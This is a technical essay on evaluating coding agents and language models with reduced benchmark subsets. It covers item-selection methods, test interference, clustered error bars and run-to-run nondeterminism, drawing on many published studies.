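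Rothermel's team started from suites that covered every branch of the program and contained many extra tests, so minimisation removed most of each suite. Wong's team generated tests at random, and its cuts were mostly smaller. The faults differed too. Rothermel's team used the collection of small programs that includes `schedule` and `printtokens`, and the researchers who had seeded the faults in those programs left out any that a large number of tests revealed.

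Suppose a tester cuts a suite from 50 tests to 10 at random. If ten of the original tests reveal a fault, the chance of keeping at least one of them is 92%. If only one test reveals it, the chance is 20%, or 80% if the tester keeps 40 tests instead of 10. Deep cuts therefore mainly risk missing faults that few tests reveal, and Rothermel's experiment combined deep cuts with such faults.

Studies with seeded faults also don't show how well a reduced suite finds faults as developers keep changing the program. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, studied 1,478 real failed builds from 32 projects. They counted a build as a loss if the reduced suite missed any fault that the full suite revealed. Losses reached 52.2% of failed builds, and the usual measures of a reduced suite's quality did not predict them well. A team that wants to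 know whether its 50 items are good enough should therefore check them on versions of the system newer than the records it used to choose them.

### Models stronger than those in the records

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran a check of this kind for language models in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method could use a new model's results on 50 items, the same number that the team with 500 items can run each week.

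They split the models in two ways. In the first, the methods used the records of a random 75% of the models to predict the scores of the rest. In the second, the methods used the records of the weakest half to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
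|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items, corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The first two rows both use random items and differ only in how they turn the results into a score. Compared with the plain average, regression cuts the error by more than a third for similar models but triples it for stronger ones. The items are as informative as before, but the regression was fitted to the relation between weak models' results and their full scores, and stronger models fall outside that range. Running more items hardly helps the regression because its error is systematic. As the sample grows from 50 to 200 items, its error falls only from 13.6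 to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error, which is due only to chance, falls from 4.6 to 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more often each new model agreed with the old ones on individual items than their overall scores would predict by chance. Nearly every method did worse on models with low agreement. Averaging a model's scores on randomly chosen items did not, because that method doesn't use other models' results.

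Their own averages contradict their conclusion that no method beats a random sample of twice the size, even when the new models resemble the old ones. For similar models, the best of 10,000 random 50-item subsets, used with regression, was off by 2.7 points, while 100 random items with a plain average were off by 3.3 points.

The last row of the table is the safest way to use old records. AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the other models' results, and then computes

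score on the subset + (average prediction for all items − average prediction for the subset)

Suppose the agent passes 80% of a random 50 items. Predictions from the records averaged 76% on those 50 items and 70% on all 500, so the sample was probably six points too easy, and subtracting those points gives an estimate of 74%. If the predictions are poor, the correction adds little, but it does not bias the estimate towards the old models. For stronger models, AIPW did better than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by only about 13% on average.

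The team can use a simple version of this with a single past run. If it takes last quarter's results as the predictions, the estimate is last quarter's full score plus the change on the 50 items. Its precision depends on how many items have changed their result since then. If 10% have changed, half in each direction, the standard deviation is 4.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the plain average. If 21% have changed, it is about 6 points, no better than the plain average. Ayyad and colleagues found that two runs of OpenHands with different models differ on 21% of items on average. Using last quarter's results this way is therefore worthwhile after a small edit to the prompt, but not after a change of model.

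Bowyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with weak and strong models. To test a different kind of novelty, they also withheld a whole family of models, such as all the Qwen models, and predicted their scores from the other families. The table gives root-mean-square errors in points, with 30 earlier models and 10% of the items.

| Method | Similar models | New family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
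| mRMR, regression with pairs | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

A new family caused almost no harm, so the methods can cope with an unfamiliar model as long as its ability lies within the range of the records. A prompt edit usually leaves the agent's score close to where it was, which is the favourable case. A switch to a stronger model is the unfavourable one, and the team already runs all 500 items on that occasion. (These benchmarks consist of quiz questions, and neither study tested a change of prompt.)

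Rankings also become less accurate. In the experiment with stronger models, the rank correlation between mRMR's predictions and the true scores fell from 0.84 to 0.51, while the correlation for random sampling stayed at 0.76.

A program-repair example suggests how quickly records can become outdated. In *Efficiently Ranking Software Variants with Minimal Benchmarks*, Matricon, Acher and colleagues (2025) used a search method called BISS to remove as many tests as possible without changing the order of the systems compared. One of their benchmarks was Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs that LLMs try to repair. With a cutoff of 1 October 2024 for the models, BISS could remove 92% of the tests on average, but with a cutoff three months later, it could remove 58%.

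Some tests that had been redundant for ranking the older models were evidently needed once newer models joined, so a subset chosen in October could easily have put the January models in the wrong order. The averages hide large differences between runs, however. An integer program still found a subset of about 4% of the tests that preserved the January order, but it needed the new models' results on the full benchmark to do so.

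### Choosing on past agent runs and testing on later ones

The study by Ayyad and colleagues comes closest to the team's situation. They collected 58 public runs of coding agents, with 31,779 trajectories. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what an agent did on one item and what it observed. The runs cover three kinds of change:

- *No change.* 45 runs in which OpenHands attempted the same items repeatedly with the same model, on 3,188 items in total.
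- *A new model or new settings.* Six runs of OpenHands on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified.
- *A new agent framework.* Seven runs on the same 500 items, by five different frameworks.

Each method chose its items using only earlier runs, and the researchers measured the error only on later runs. Because there were only six or seven runs, they built 1,000 smaller benchmarks for the second and third kinds of change, each with 250 of the 500 items. Pass rates on these benchmarks ranged from 10% to 90% in the earliest run. A 10% subset of each has 25 items.

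The best of the simple methods groups items by how many earlier runs passed them. With three earlier runs, there are four groups, from items that never passed to items that always did. The method then picks items at random from each group in proportion to the group's size, so if 40% of the items always passed, 40% of the subset comes from that group.

The more elaborate method replaces that random choice with one based on the agent's trajectories. It first removes words such as "passed" that would reveal the outcome. An embedding model then turns each step into a list of numbers, and the method summarises each trajectory by the mean and spread of those numbers, together with the first, middle and last steps. Within each group, it picks the items on which the agent behaved most typically, meaning those whose summaries lie closest to the group's average.

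The table gives the median root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for subsets of 10%.

| How the method chooses items | No change | New model or settings | New framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| In proportion from each software project | 4.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| In proportion from mostly passed and mostly failed items | 2.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| In proportion from each pass count | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
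| Most typical trajectories within each pass count | not reported | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the pass counts. They reduced the error by 2.3 points after a change of model and by 3.0 points after a change of framework, and trajectories reduced it by a further 0.7 and 0.2 points respectively. With subsets of 5% or 10%, average error was 3% to 11% lower with trajectories than with pass counts. With subsets of 20% or 30%, this gain remained after a change of model but disappeared after a change of framework. Sorting by software project barely helped.

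Pass counts work because an item's relative difficulty is more stable than its result. Of the 21% of items whose results changed between two model runs, most were ones that older models had failed and newer models solved. The small benchmarks with a 10% pass rate in the earliest run reached 42% under a later model, yet they remained the hardest on every run. For these agents, the second premise holds in a weak form. Old records show which items are hard, even though they don't reliably predict whether the next version will pass a particular item, and a subset with the right mix of hard and easy items gives a better estimate of the score.

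Large errors remain possible. Ayyad and colleagues recorded each subset's largest error on any later run, and repeated every random method with 500 different draws. The figures below are for 10% subsets, in percentage points.

| Method and draw | New model or settings | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| Random, typical draw | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Random, worst draw | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Pass counts, typical draw | 9.6 | 9.6 |
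| Pass counts, 95th-percentile draw | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Pass counts, worst draw | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Typical trajectories, which give one fixed subset | 8.6 | 9.0 |

These figures summarise many benchmarks, and a single case can be worse. In one draw of 12 items by pass count, the agent passed every item with the model Kimi K2, so the subset's score was 100%, although the true score was 43%.

The paper reports that trajectories reduce the largest error by 38% to 46%, but this compares the fixed subset with an unlucky random draw. Compared with a typical draw, the reduction is 4% to 11%. Using a fixed subset avoids unlucky draws, but the subset itself can be an unlucky choice. To check whether the trajectories help, the researchers compared the fixed subset's average error with the middle 95% of the random draws. After a change of model, the fixed subset's error was below this range on 20% of the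 benchmarks and above it on 2%. A fixed subset that carried no information about behaviour would have fallen above and below the range equally often. However, the 1,000 benchmarks are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same 500 items and the same few runs, and two of them typically share half their items.

Whether a team should build the trajectory method depends on how small its subset is. With 50 of 500 items, the team is in the range where the method helped. But the method needs an embedding model and cleaning rules that someone has to review for each benchmark, while grouping by pass count needs only a spreadsheet. Ayyad and colleagues recommend using at least three past runs and avoiding very old ones. Their advice is meant for a team that runs the full benchmark before each weekly release. The team with quarterly runs would need nine months to collect three, and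 by then the first may be out of date.

Ayyad and colleagues also checked the saving in tokens. A full run of the 500 items used between 335 million and 945 million tokens, depending on the model. Input made up 99.3% of the total, because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Token use therefore grows faster than the number of steps. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent took 2.2 times as many steps as with GPT-5 but used 2.7 times as many tokens.

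A 10% subset costs 10% of a full run on average. The subset with the most typical trajectories cost 10.5%, so longer items do not explain its better accuracy. But one item can cost up to 492 times as much as another. In the run with the widest spread, the middle 95% of random 10% subsets cost between 5.7% and 15.0% of the full run. With that spread, 50 random items could cost the team anywhere from $46 to $120, so the team should add up the items' recorded costs before starting the run.

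### The case for random subsets

If the main benefit of old records is to get the mix of difficulty right, a large enough random sample might do without them. *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses only how many items to run and picks the items at random. It takes full results from a few models, seven in the main experiment, and draws 10,000 random subsets of each candidate size. For each subset it records the largest error on any of the models, and at each size it takes the 95th percentile of these errors. It stops at the first size where this percentile is less than one percentage point lower than at the previous size.

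| Benchmark | Items kept | Average error on the seven models | 95th percentile of the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 250 of 541 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 400 of 1,319 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| MMLU | 1,500 of 14,042 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

At these sizes, choosing items in proportion from each category, or from clusters of similar text, was no better than choosing at random. The subsets also worked on four other models, some much larger, with average errors of 0.7 points on MMLU and 1.6 on GSM8K. The worst result came from a version of Phi-4-mini compressed to run on a laptop chip. Its IFEval score was off by 8.2 points, although its scores on the other two benchmarks were each off by less than one point.

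Das and colleagues report an average error 12 times lower than that of tinyBenchmarks on MMLU, but MINCE used 1,500 items and tinyBenchmarks used 100. The figure of 0.4 points also comes from one lucky draw, and the average over 100 draws was 0.85. The stopping rule depends on the improvement per step, and the step was 50 items on IFEval and 500 on MMLU, so a different step size could give a different result. The main obstacle for the team is size, because every subset has at least 250 items, and 250 calls would cost $400 a week.

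With 50 items, random draws vary more. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that most random subsets have small errors but a few have very large ones, because the same items tend to be hard for different language models. A draw that is too easy raises nearly every model's score, so averaging over more models does not cancel the error.

Their remedy, BestRand, keeps the random draws but rejects the unrepresentative ones:

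1. Draw a random pool of items, several times larger than the subset.
2. Run a few inexpensive models, called probes, on the whole pool.
3. Draw many random subsets from the pool, and compare each probe's score on the subset with its score on the pool.
4. Keep the subset for which these scores match best, and use it for every new model.

How much this can help depends on how well the probes' results predict an item's difficulty for other models. If they explain a share R² of the variation in difficulty, perfect matching multiplies the standard deviation of the shared error by √(1 − R²). With an R² of 50%, that standard deviation falls by 29%.

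On ten agent benchmarks, with 10% of the items, BestRand had an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 for random sampling, 6.0 for tinyBenchmarks and 7.8 for Anchor Points. Random sampling would need about a quarter more items to match BestRand, so the gain is useful but not dramatic. Ling and colleagues report that BestRand lowered the error by 21.8% on average when the new models differed from the old ones in ability, family or date.

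The team can use the method without running probes, because its quarterly runs already cover all 500 items. It can draw 10,000 sets of 50 and keep the one whose scores on those past runs are closest to the full scores. Like grouping by pass count, this corrects a draw that is too easy or too hard.

When the new model falls within the range of the old ones, careful selection and regression are much better than random subsets. In the experiments by Bowyer and colleagues, random sampling would need about 27% of the items to match mRMR with 10%. But mRMR used results from 30 earlier models. Thirty full runs would cost the team $24,000, enough for 300 weeks of its $80 evaluations. The case for careful selection is therefore convincing for public benchmarks, where the records are free, and much less so for a private set of items.

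### A regression that no record contains

All these comparisons measure error in the overall score. A team that reruns its items after a change also wants to know whether anything has stopped working, and old results may not show that.

Suppose this week's prompt includes a new warning about destructive commands, and the agent now refuses to delete files. Twelve of the 500 items require it to delete something. The agent passed all twelve in every quarterly run, so in the response matrix they look just like the other items that always passed.

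Methods that select informative items will leave out these twelve. An item that every earlier version passed has no mutual information with the full score, so mRMR has no basis for selecting it, and Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR concentrates on items of medium difficulty. Grouping by pass count is safer because the items that always passed get their full share of the subset, but it doesn't identify which of them need the agent to delete a file. Choosing the most typical trajectories may leave out all twelve if deleting files is unusual. Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss new and unusual failures after a change of framework. They suggest a variant that reserves a tenth of the places for the most unusual items, but after a change of framework it estimated the score less accurately than random draws from the pass-count groups when the subset was 20% or 30% of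 the benchmark.

A random draw of 50 items has a 72% chance of including at least one of the twelve. If the team draws a new subset every week, the chance rises to 92% after two weeks. A fixed subset, such as the one the OpenHands code draws, has a 28% chance of containing none of them, in which case the team will not see the problem until the next quarterly run. New draws make weekly scores harder to compare, but the team can correct for this with last quarter's results on the same items.

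The score alone would not reveal the twelve new failures, because they lower it by 2.4 points, well within the error of a 50-item estimate. The team has to look at individual items and notice that one that had always passed has now failed.

Software testers have less of this difficulty because they can usually look up which tests an edit affects. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is to read the edit and think about which tasks it could affect. The person who wrote the warning about destructive commands might well think of deleting files, and could reserve ten of the 50 places for items that involve it. Filling the other 40 places at random would still give a 64% chance of catching the problem if nobody had thought of it.

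## Two kinds of independence between tests

The team can run 50 items instead of 500 only if those 50 would give the same results without the other 450. This is the third premise, non-interference. Testers often call it independence, but statisticians use that word differently. They call two results independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. The 40 date items are independent only in the testers' sense. The agent attempts each one in a separate call, so none can affect another, but all 40 fail together because the agent makes the same mistake about February.

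### Software tests that interfere

Suppose one test creates a file and a later test reads it. The later test fails if a tester runs it first or drops the test that creates the file. In their 2014 study of the assumption that tests are independent, Zhang and colleagues collected 96 such order-dependent tests from the issue trackers of five open-source organisations. At least 59 of them depended on a variable that stayed in memory from one test to the next.

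In 94 of the 96 cases, the dependence caused a false alarm. A user of Eclipse, a programming tool, reported 49 failures that appeared whenever she ran certain other tests first, and the developers took more than a month to establish that the program was fine. In the other two cases, the dependence hid a real fault. Apache CLI, a library for reading command-line options, set a default value only after a program had called a reset function. Both tests would have revealed this, but in the usual order earlier tests had already called the function, so both tests passed and the fault remained for three years.

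Order-dependent tests are rare but unevenly spread. Zhang and colleagues found 29 among 4,176 human-written tests for four Java programs, and 18 of them were in one program with only 75 tests. Each of five prioritisation methods changed the results of 11 to 16 tests in that program, and of at most one test in the other three.

In *Dependent-Test-Aware Regression Testing Techniques*, Lam, Shi and colleagues examined eleven Java suites that they already knew contained dependent tests. Of the 3,372 tests in these suites, 111 were dependent. Regression-testing methods caused false failures in nine of the eleven suites. The results separate the effect of leaving tests out from the effect of reordering them.

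| What the method did | Order-dependent tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Selected tests affected by a code change, in the original order | 1% |
| Selected the same tests, then reordered them by coverage | 5–31% |
| Kept every test, reordered by coverage | 5–25% |
| Dealt the tests out to 2–16 machines, in the original order | 2% |

The setup in the last row is the closest to running a subset, because each machine runs only a scattered part of the suite. A test that depends on an earlier test fails when that test is missing, but a test that another one spoils usually fails only when the order changes. The low figures in the first and last rows suggest that spoiling was the more common problem in these suites. That is encouraging for minimisation, although neither study deleted tests permanently.

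Lam and colleagues also built a repair method that takes a list of known dependencies and moves or adds tests until the new order respects them all. This removed 80% of the false failures, and the extra tests lengthened the runs by only 1%. Starting a fresh process for every test is simpler, but it took 10 to 138 times as long in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

### Separate model calls and four exceptions

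With a language model, the fresh start normally requires no extra work. In a stateless call, the model computes its answer from the request and its fixed weights, and keeps nothing for the next request. An item's result is therefore the same whether it runs alongside 49 or 499 others, apart from small numerical effects when a server processes several requests together. Separate stateless calls meet the premise better than unit tests, which often share one process and its memory. But the software around the model can still cause items to interfere with each other.

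Some agents save notes in a memory that persists between tasks. Suppose items 12 and 40 concern the same software project, and during item 12 the agent writes down how to run that project's tests. If item 40 passes only with that note, dropping item 12 makes item 40 fail. The team can prevent this by starting every item from the same copy of the memory. If it wants to test the memory itself, it should treat the whole sequence as one item. Earlier messages in a long conversation can affect later results in a similar way. *AMEL* (2026) found statistically significant shifts in models' judgements as messages accumulated.

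Agents can also share an environment or an account. Anthropic defines the outcome of an agent's task as the final state of its environment, such as whether a reservation exists in a database. Suppose two items require the agent to book the same flight for the same test customer. If the first reservation is still in the database, the second item passes even when the agent does nothing, much as the earlier tests hid the fault in Apache CLI. Running an item can also change its own result the next week. One of the 96 tests gave a different result on its second run because it had altered a database that it also read. The team should restore the database before every call.

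Rate limits and timeouts link the results of otherwise unrelated items. Suppose the quarterly run uses 100 agents at once, and the provider limits how many requests the team can make per minute. Some agents wait so long for the model that they exceed their time limit and fail. In the weekly run, with ten agents at a time, the same items pass, and the team wrongly credits the new prompt.

The best evidence on such effects comes from varying computing resources rather than the number of items. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model attempted the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power, ranging from a strict limit to no limit. Between those two extremes, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks and the pass rate rose by six points. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory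 raised the pass rate by only 1.5 points. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly at busy times, but has not measured this. Terminal-Bench used the same approach to reset its limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than version 3.0. A team can reduce the risk by always running the same number of agents at once and retrying calls that end in an infrastructure error.

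The fourth exception arises after the agent has finished, when a team saves money by asking a model to grade many answers in one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) graded the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. In one case, a small model marked a student's correct biology answer as correct when graded alone and in one batch, but as partly correct in two other batches.

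New batches changed 11% to 22% of five small models' decisions and 6% to 15% of four larger models' decisions on two tasks, judging harmful comments and marking short answers. Some of these changes were ordinary instability, but rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed far fewer decisions. Agreement with human labels barely changed, so a check of overall accuracy would have missed the changed decisions. On an easier task, giving reviews star ratings, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

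At the rates for the two harder tasks, between 3 and 11 of 50 verdicts could change just because the answers were graded alongside different ones. A majority vote over nine orders of the same batch still left more than half of these changes, because the batch contained the same answers each time. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous answers one per prompt and caching the shared instructions, which recovers most of the saving from batching.

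### Why minimisation needs correlated items

Non-interference makes it safe to run an item alone, but it doesn't help the team infer the results of the items left out. The team can infer those only if they correlate with the results it has, so minimisation needs items to be statistically dependent. According to Ling and colleagues, this overlap is why benchmarks can be shrunk at all. Identical columns in a response matrix record it.

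Suppose a reading test has 500 questions, five on each of 100 passages. Questions on the same passage form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results of two questions from the same cluster. Say the model fails 27% of all questions, and the team runs one question from a passage and drops another.

| ρ | Chance that the dropped question fails if the kept one fails | Chance that it fails if the kept one passes |
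|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

With ρ = 0, the kept question says nothing about its neighbour. With ρ = 1, running both would be a waste. (A later version of the model may have a different ρ.)

### Error bars for clustered items

The ordinary standard error of a pass rate s on n items is √(s(1 − s)/n), which assumes that the results are independent. For a pass rate of 73% on 500 questions, it is 2.0 percentage points. It measures the uncertainty in the model's pass rate on the wider population of questions from which the 500 came.

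If the team only wants to estimate the score on the 500 items, an estimate from 50 individual items drawn at random has the standard deviation of 6.0 points calculated earlier. This holds however strongly the items are correlated, because the draw is random. Clusters matter when the team draws whole clusters or wants to generalise beyond its own items.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The formula is

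SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where s_i is the result on item i, s̄ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If two questions on a passage both score above average, or both below, their product is positive and the error bar widens. If clusters have nothing in common internally, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary error bar remains.

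Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each mathematics question translated into ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent number of independent questions |
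|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries less than half the information about the model's average score.

For clusters of equal size m, the calculation reduces to one number. Each item has m − 1 neighbours, and each neighbour adds a covariance of ρ times the variance of one result. The variance of the average is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With five questions per passage and ρ = 0.4, it is

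1 + (5 − 1) × 0.4 = 2.6

The 500 questions thus provide as much information as about 192 independent ones (500/2.6). The standard error grows by a factor of √2.6, from 2.0 to 3.2 points.

The design effect can be far larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions generated from each rule. With ρ close to 0.90, its design effect is about 40, so the whole benchmark is equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. The margin of error on a score of 75% grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

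Qiu (2026) checked such predictions against real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The test used GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The simple formula underestimated this increase because the 100-template design drew from a large share of the available templates, which made it unusually precise. With a correction for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52.

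Coding tasks from the same software project are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.03 to 0.04 within projects. Even so, 40 tasks, with 20 from each of two projects, were only as informative as about 26 tasks drawn at random. A team should therefore spread its items over many projects, but it need not treat every project as a single item.

A comparison between two versions needs its own ρ, because its uncertainty depends on whether the differences between their results cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the design effect for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as clusters. The median was 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because most of the gap between the models came from particular subjects. A prompt edit that breaks one kind of task would produce the same pattern.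 The library *evalci* (2026) provides clustered and paired error bars for tables of item results.

### Keeping one item per cluster

If extra questions on a passage add little, a team with a small budget should spread its calls over more passages. The table continues the example with ρ = 0.4 and a pass rate of 73%.

| Questions run | Passages | Equivalent number of independent questions | Standard error |
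|---|---|---|---|
| 500, five per passage | 100 | 192 | 3.2 points |
| 100, one per passage | 100 | 100 | 4.4 points |
| 100, five per passage | 20 | 38 | 7.2 points |
| 50, one per passage | 50 | 50 | 6.3 points |
| 50, five per passage | 10 | 19 | 10.1 points |

Asking one question per passage keeps 52% of the information with 20% of the calls. A second question on every passage adds as much information as 43 more independent questions would, a third adds as much as 24, a fourth 15 and a fifth about 10.

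The saving is less attractive to a team looking for failures. The full set contains 135 failures, and keeping one question per passage reveals about 27 of them. Of the 108 it misses, about 47 are in passages whose kept question passed, so the results would give the team no reason to look there.

The plain average can also be wrong when clusters differ in size, because one date item would stand for all 40. To estimate the full score, the team has to weight each kept item by the size of its cluster, as Anchor Points does. But a single lucky pass on the date item would then raise the estimate by eight points. With 50 places to fill, it is safer to keep four date items, in proportion to their share of the full set.

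Qiu found a bias of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. Giving every eligible project an equal chance of selection, whatever its size, made the unweighted average three to four points too low. The team doesn't need weights if the clusters are the same size, or if it wants every passage or cause to count equally.

A subset with one item per cluster can't be used to estimate ρ because it has no pairs from the same cluster, and a subset with only a few clusters gives a poor estimate. Miller therefore advises drawing whole clusters when the purpose is to measure the variance, and the team's quarterly runs already contain them. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that results from three earlier systems predicted the effect of concentrating tasks in two projects nearly as well as results from ten. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for evaluations with fewer than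 a few hundred items, so the team should treat the error bars on its 50 weekly results as approximate even if it has the right ρ.

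## Items that pass on one call and fail on the next

A team that makes one call per item relies on the fourth premise, that one run is enough to determine a test's result. But some software tests, known as flaky tests, can both pass and fail on the same code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) gives figures from Google, whose testing system recorded an average of 1.6 million test failures a day over 15 months. Flaky tests caused about 73,000 of those daily failures, or 4.56%.

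When a test failed, Google reran it ten times on the same version of the code and labelled it flaky if it passed even once. Luo and colleagues call this a workaround, because a flaky test usually has a cause that a developer can remove. They inspected 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in Apache projects, and could identify the cause in 161. In 74 of these, the test did not wait properly for something to finish. One test for the database HBase paused for two seconds while a server started, and failed whenever the server took longer. The developers removed the flakiness by making the test wait for the server's reply.

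Some flaky tests also reveal real bugs. In 24% of the cases, the fix changed the program itself, and nearly all of those changes repaired a bug. Deleting those tests would have removed evidence of the bugs.

An evaluation item that passes on 70% of calls may have nothing wrong with it. The variation comes from the agent, and users will encounter it too. Google's rule would lead a team to dismiss real regressions in such items as flakiness, because a single pass in ten reruns is enough. If a new prompt lowers an item's pass probability from 0.9 to 0.7, ten reruns are almost certain to include a pass (the chance of ten failures is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million). Even if the probability fell to 0.1, they would include one 65% of the time.

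### Why identical calls differ

The most familiar source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model draws one at random using those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

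The results differ because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but adding 0.1 after the subtraction gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. Users can't control how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them.

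Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This made the server slower, and in one speed test 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the approach. Teams that run an open model on their own machines can use it, but teams that buy calls from a provider depend on what the provider offers.

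Agents add more variation because their tools can respond differently or at different speeds, and because each step depends on the ones before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent on a Django issue at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

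Model graders can also be inconsistent. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats each grade as the true score plus random noise and studies how many times to grade each answer.

Lowering the temperature can reduce this inconsistency, but it also changes the system under test. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, with the same agent framework. Miller adds a statistical objection, which can be illustrated with a set of true-or-false questions whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so each pass probability becomes either 0 or 1. The variance between calls falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, so the score from one call per question is exactly as uncertain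 as before, and repeating the calls no longer reduces that uncertainty.

### How much results vary

Several recent studies ran identical configurations more than once. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 LeetCode programming problems five times each, with a single answer per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and agent framework on SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) measured coding agents on web development tasks at temperature zero, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) used 107 operations research tasks. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared how well a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, found the causes of software incidents.

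An item is mixed if it passed on some of the runs and failed on others.

| Study | System | Runs compared | Mixed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 16 models, single answers | 5 | 20% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2, coding agent | 5 | 27% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview, coding agent | 5 | 37% |
| *WatchPoint* | M2.7, coding agent | 2 | 11.5% |
| *WatchPoint* | GLM-5, coding agent | 2 | 12.7% |
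| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 3 | 31% |
| *Free to Look, Free to Reason* | Luna | 3 | 30–36% |
| *Free to Look, Free to Reason* | Sol | 3 | 7–8% |

More runs reveal more items with mixed results, so only rows with the same number of runs are comparable. Over five runs, the two agents gave mixed results more often than the models that answered in one go, although the temperatures and tasks also differed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found the most variation on tasks involving several applications, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow.

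Moving from Luna to the stronger Sol added only 2 to 7 points to the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts. Most of the improvement came from cases that Luna solved sometimes and Sol solved every time. A team that looks only for items its agent never solves would miss most of an improvement like this, and most of an equivalent regression.

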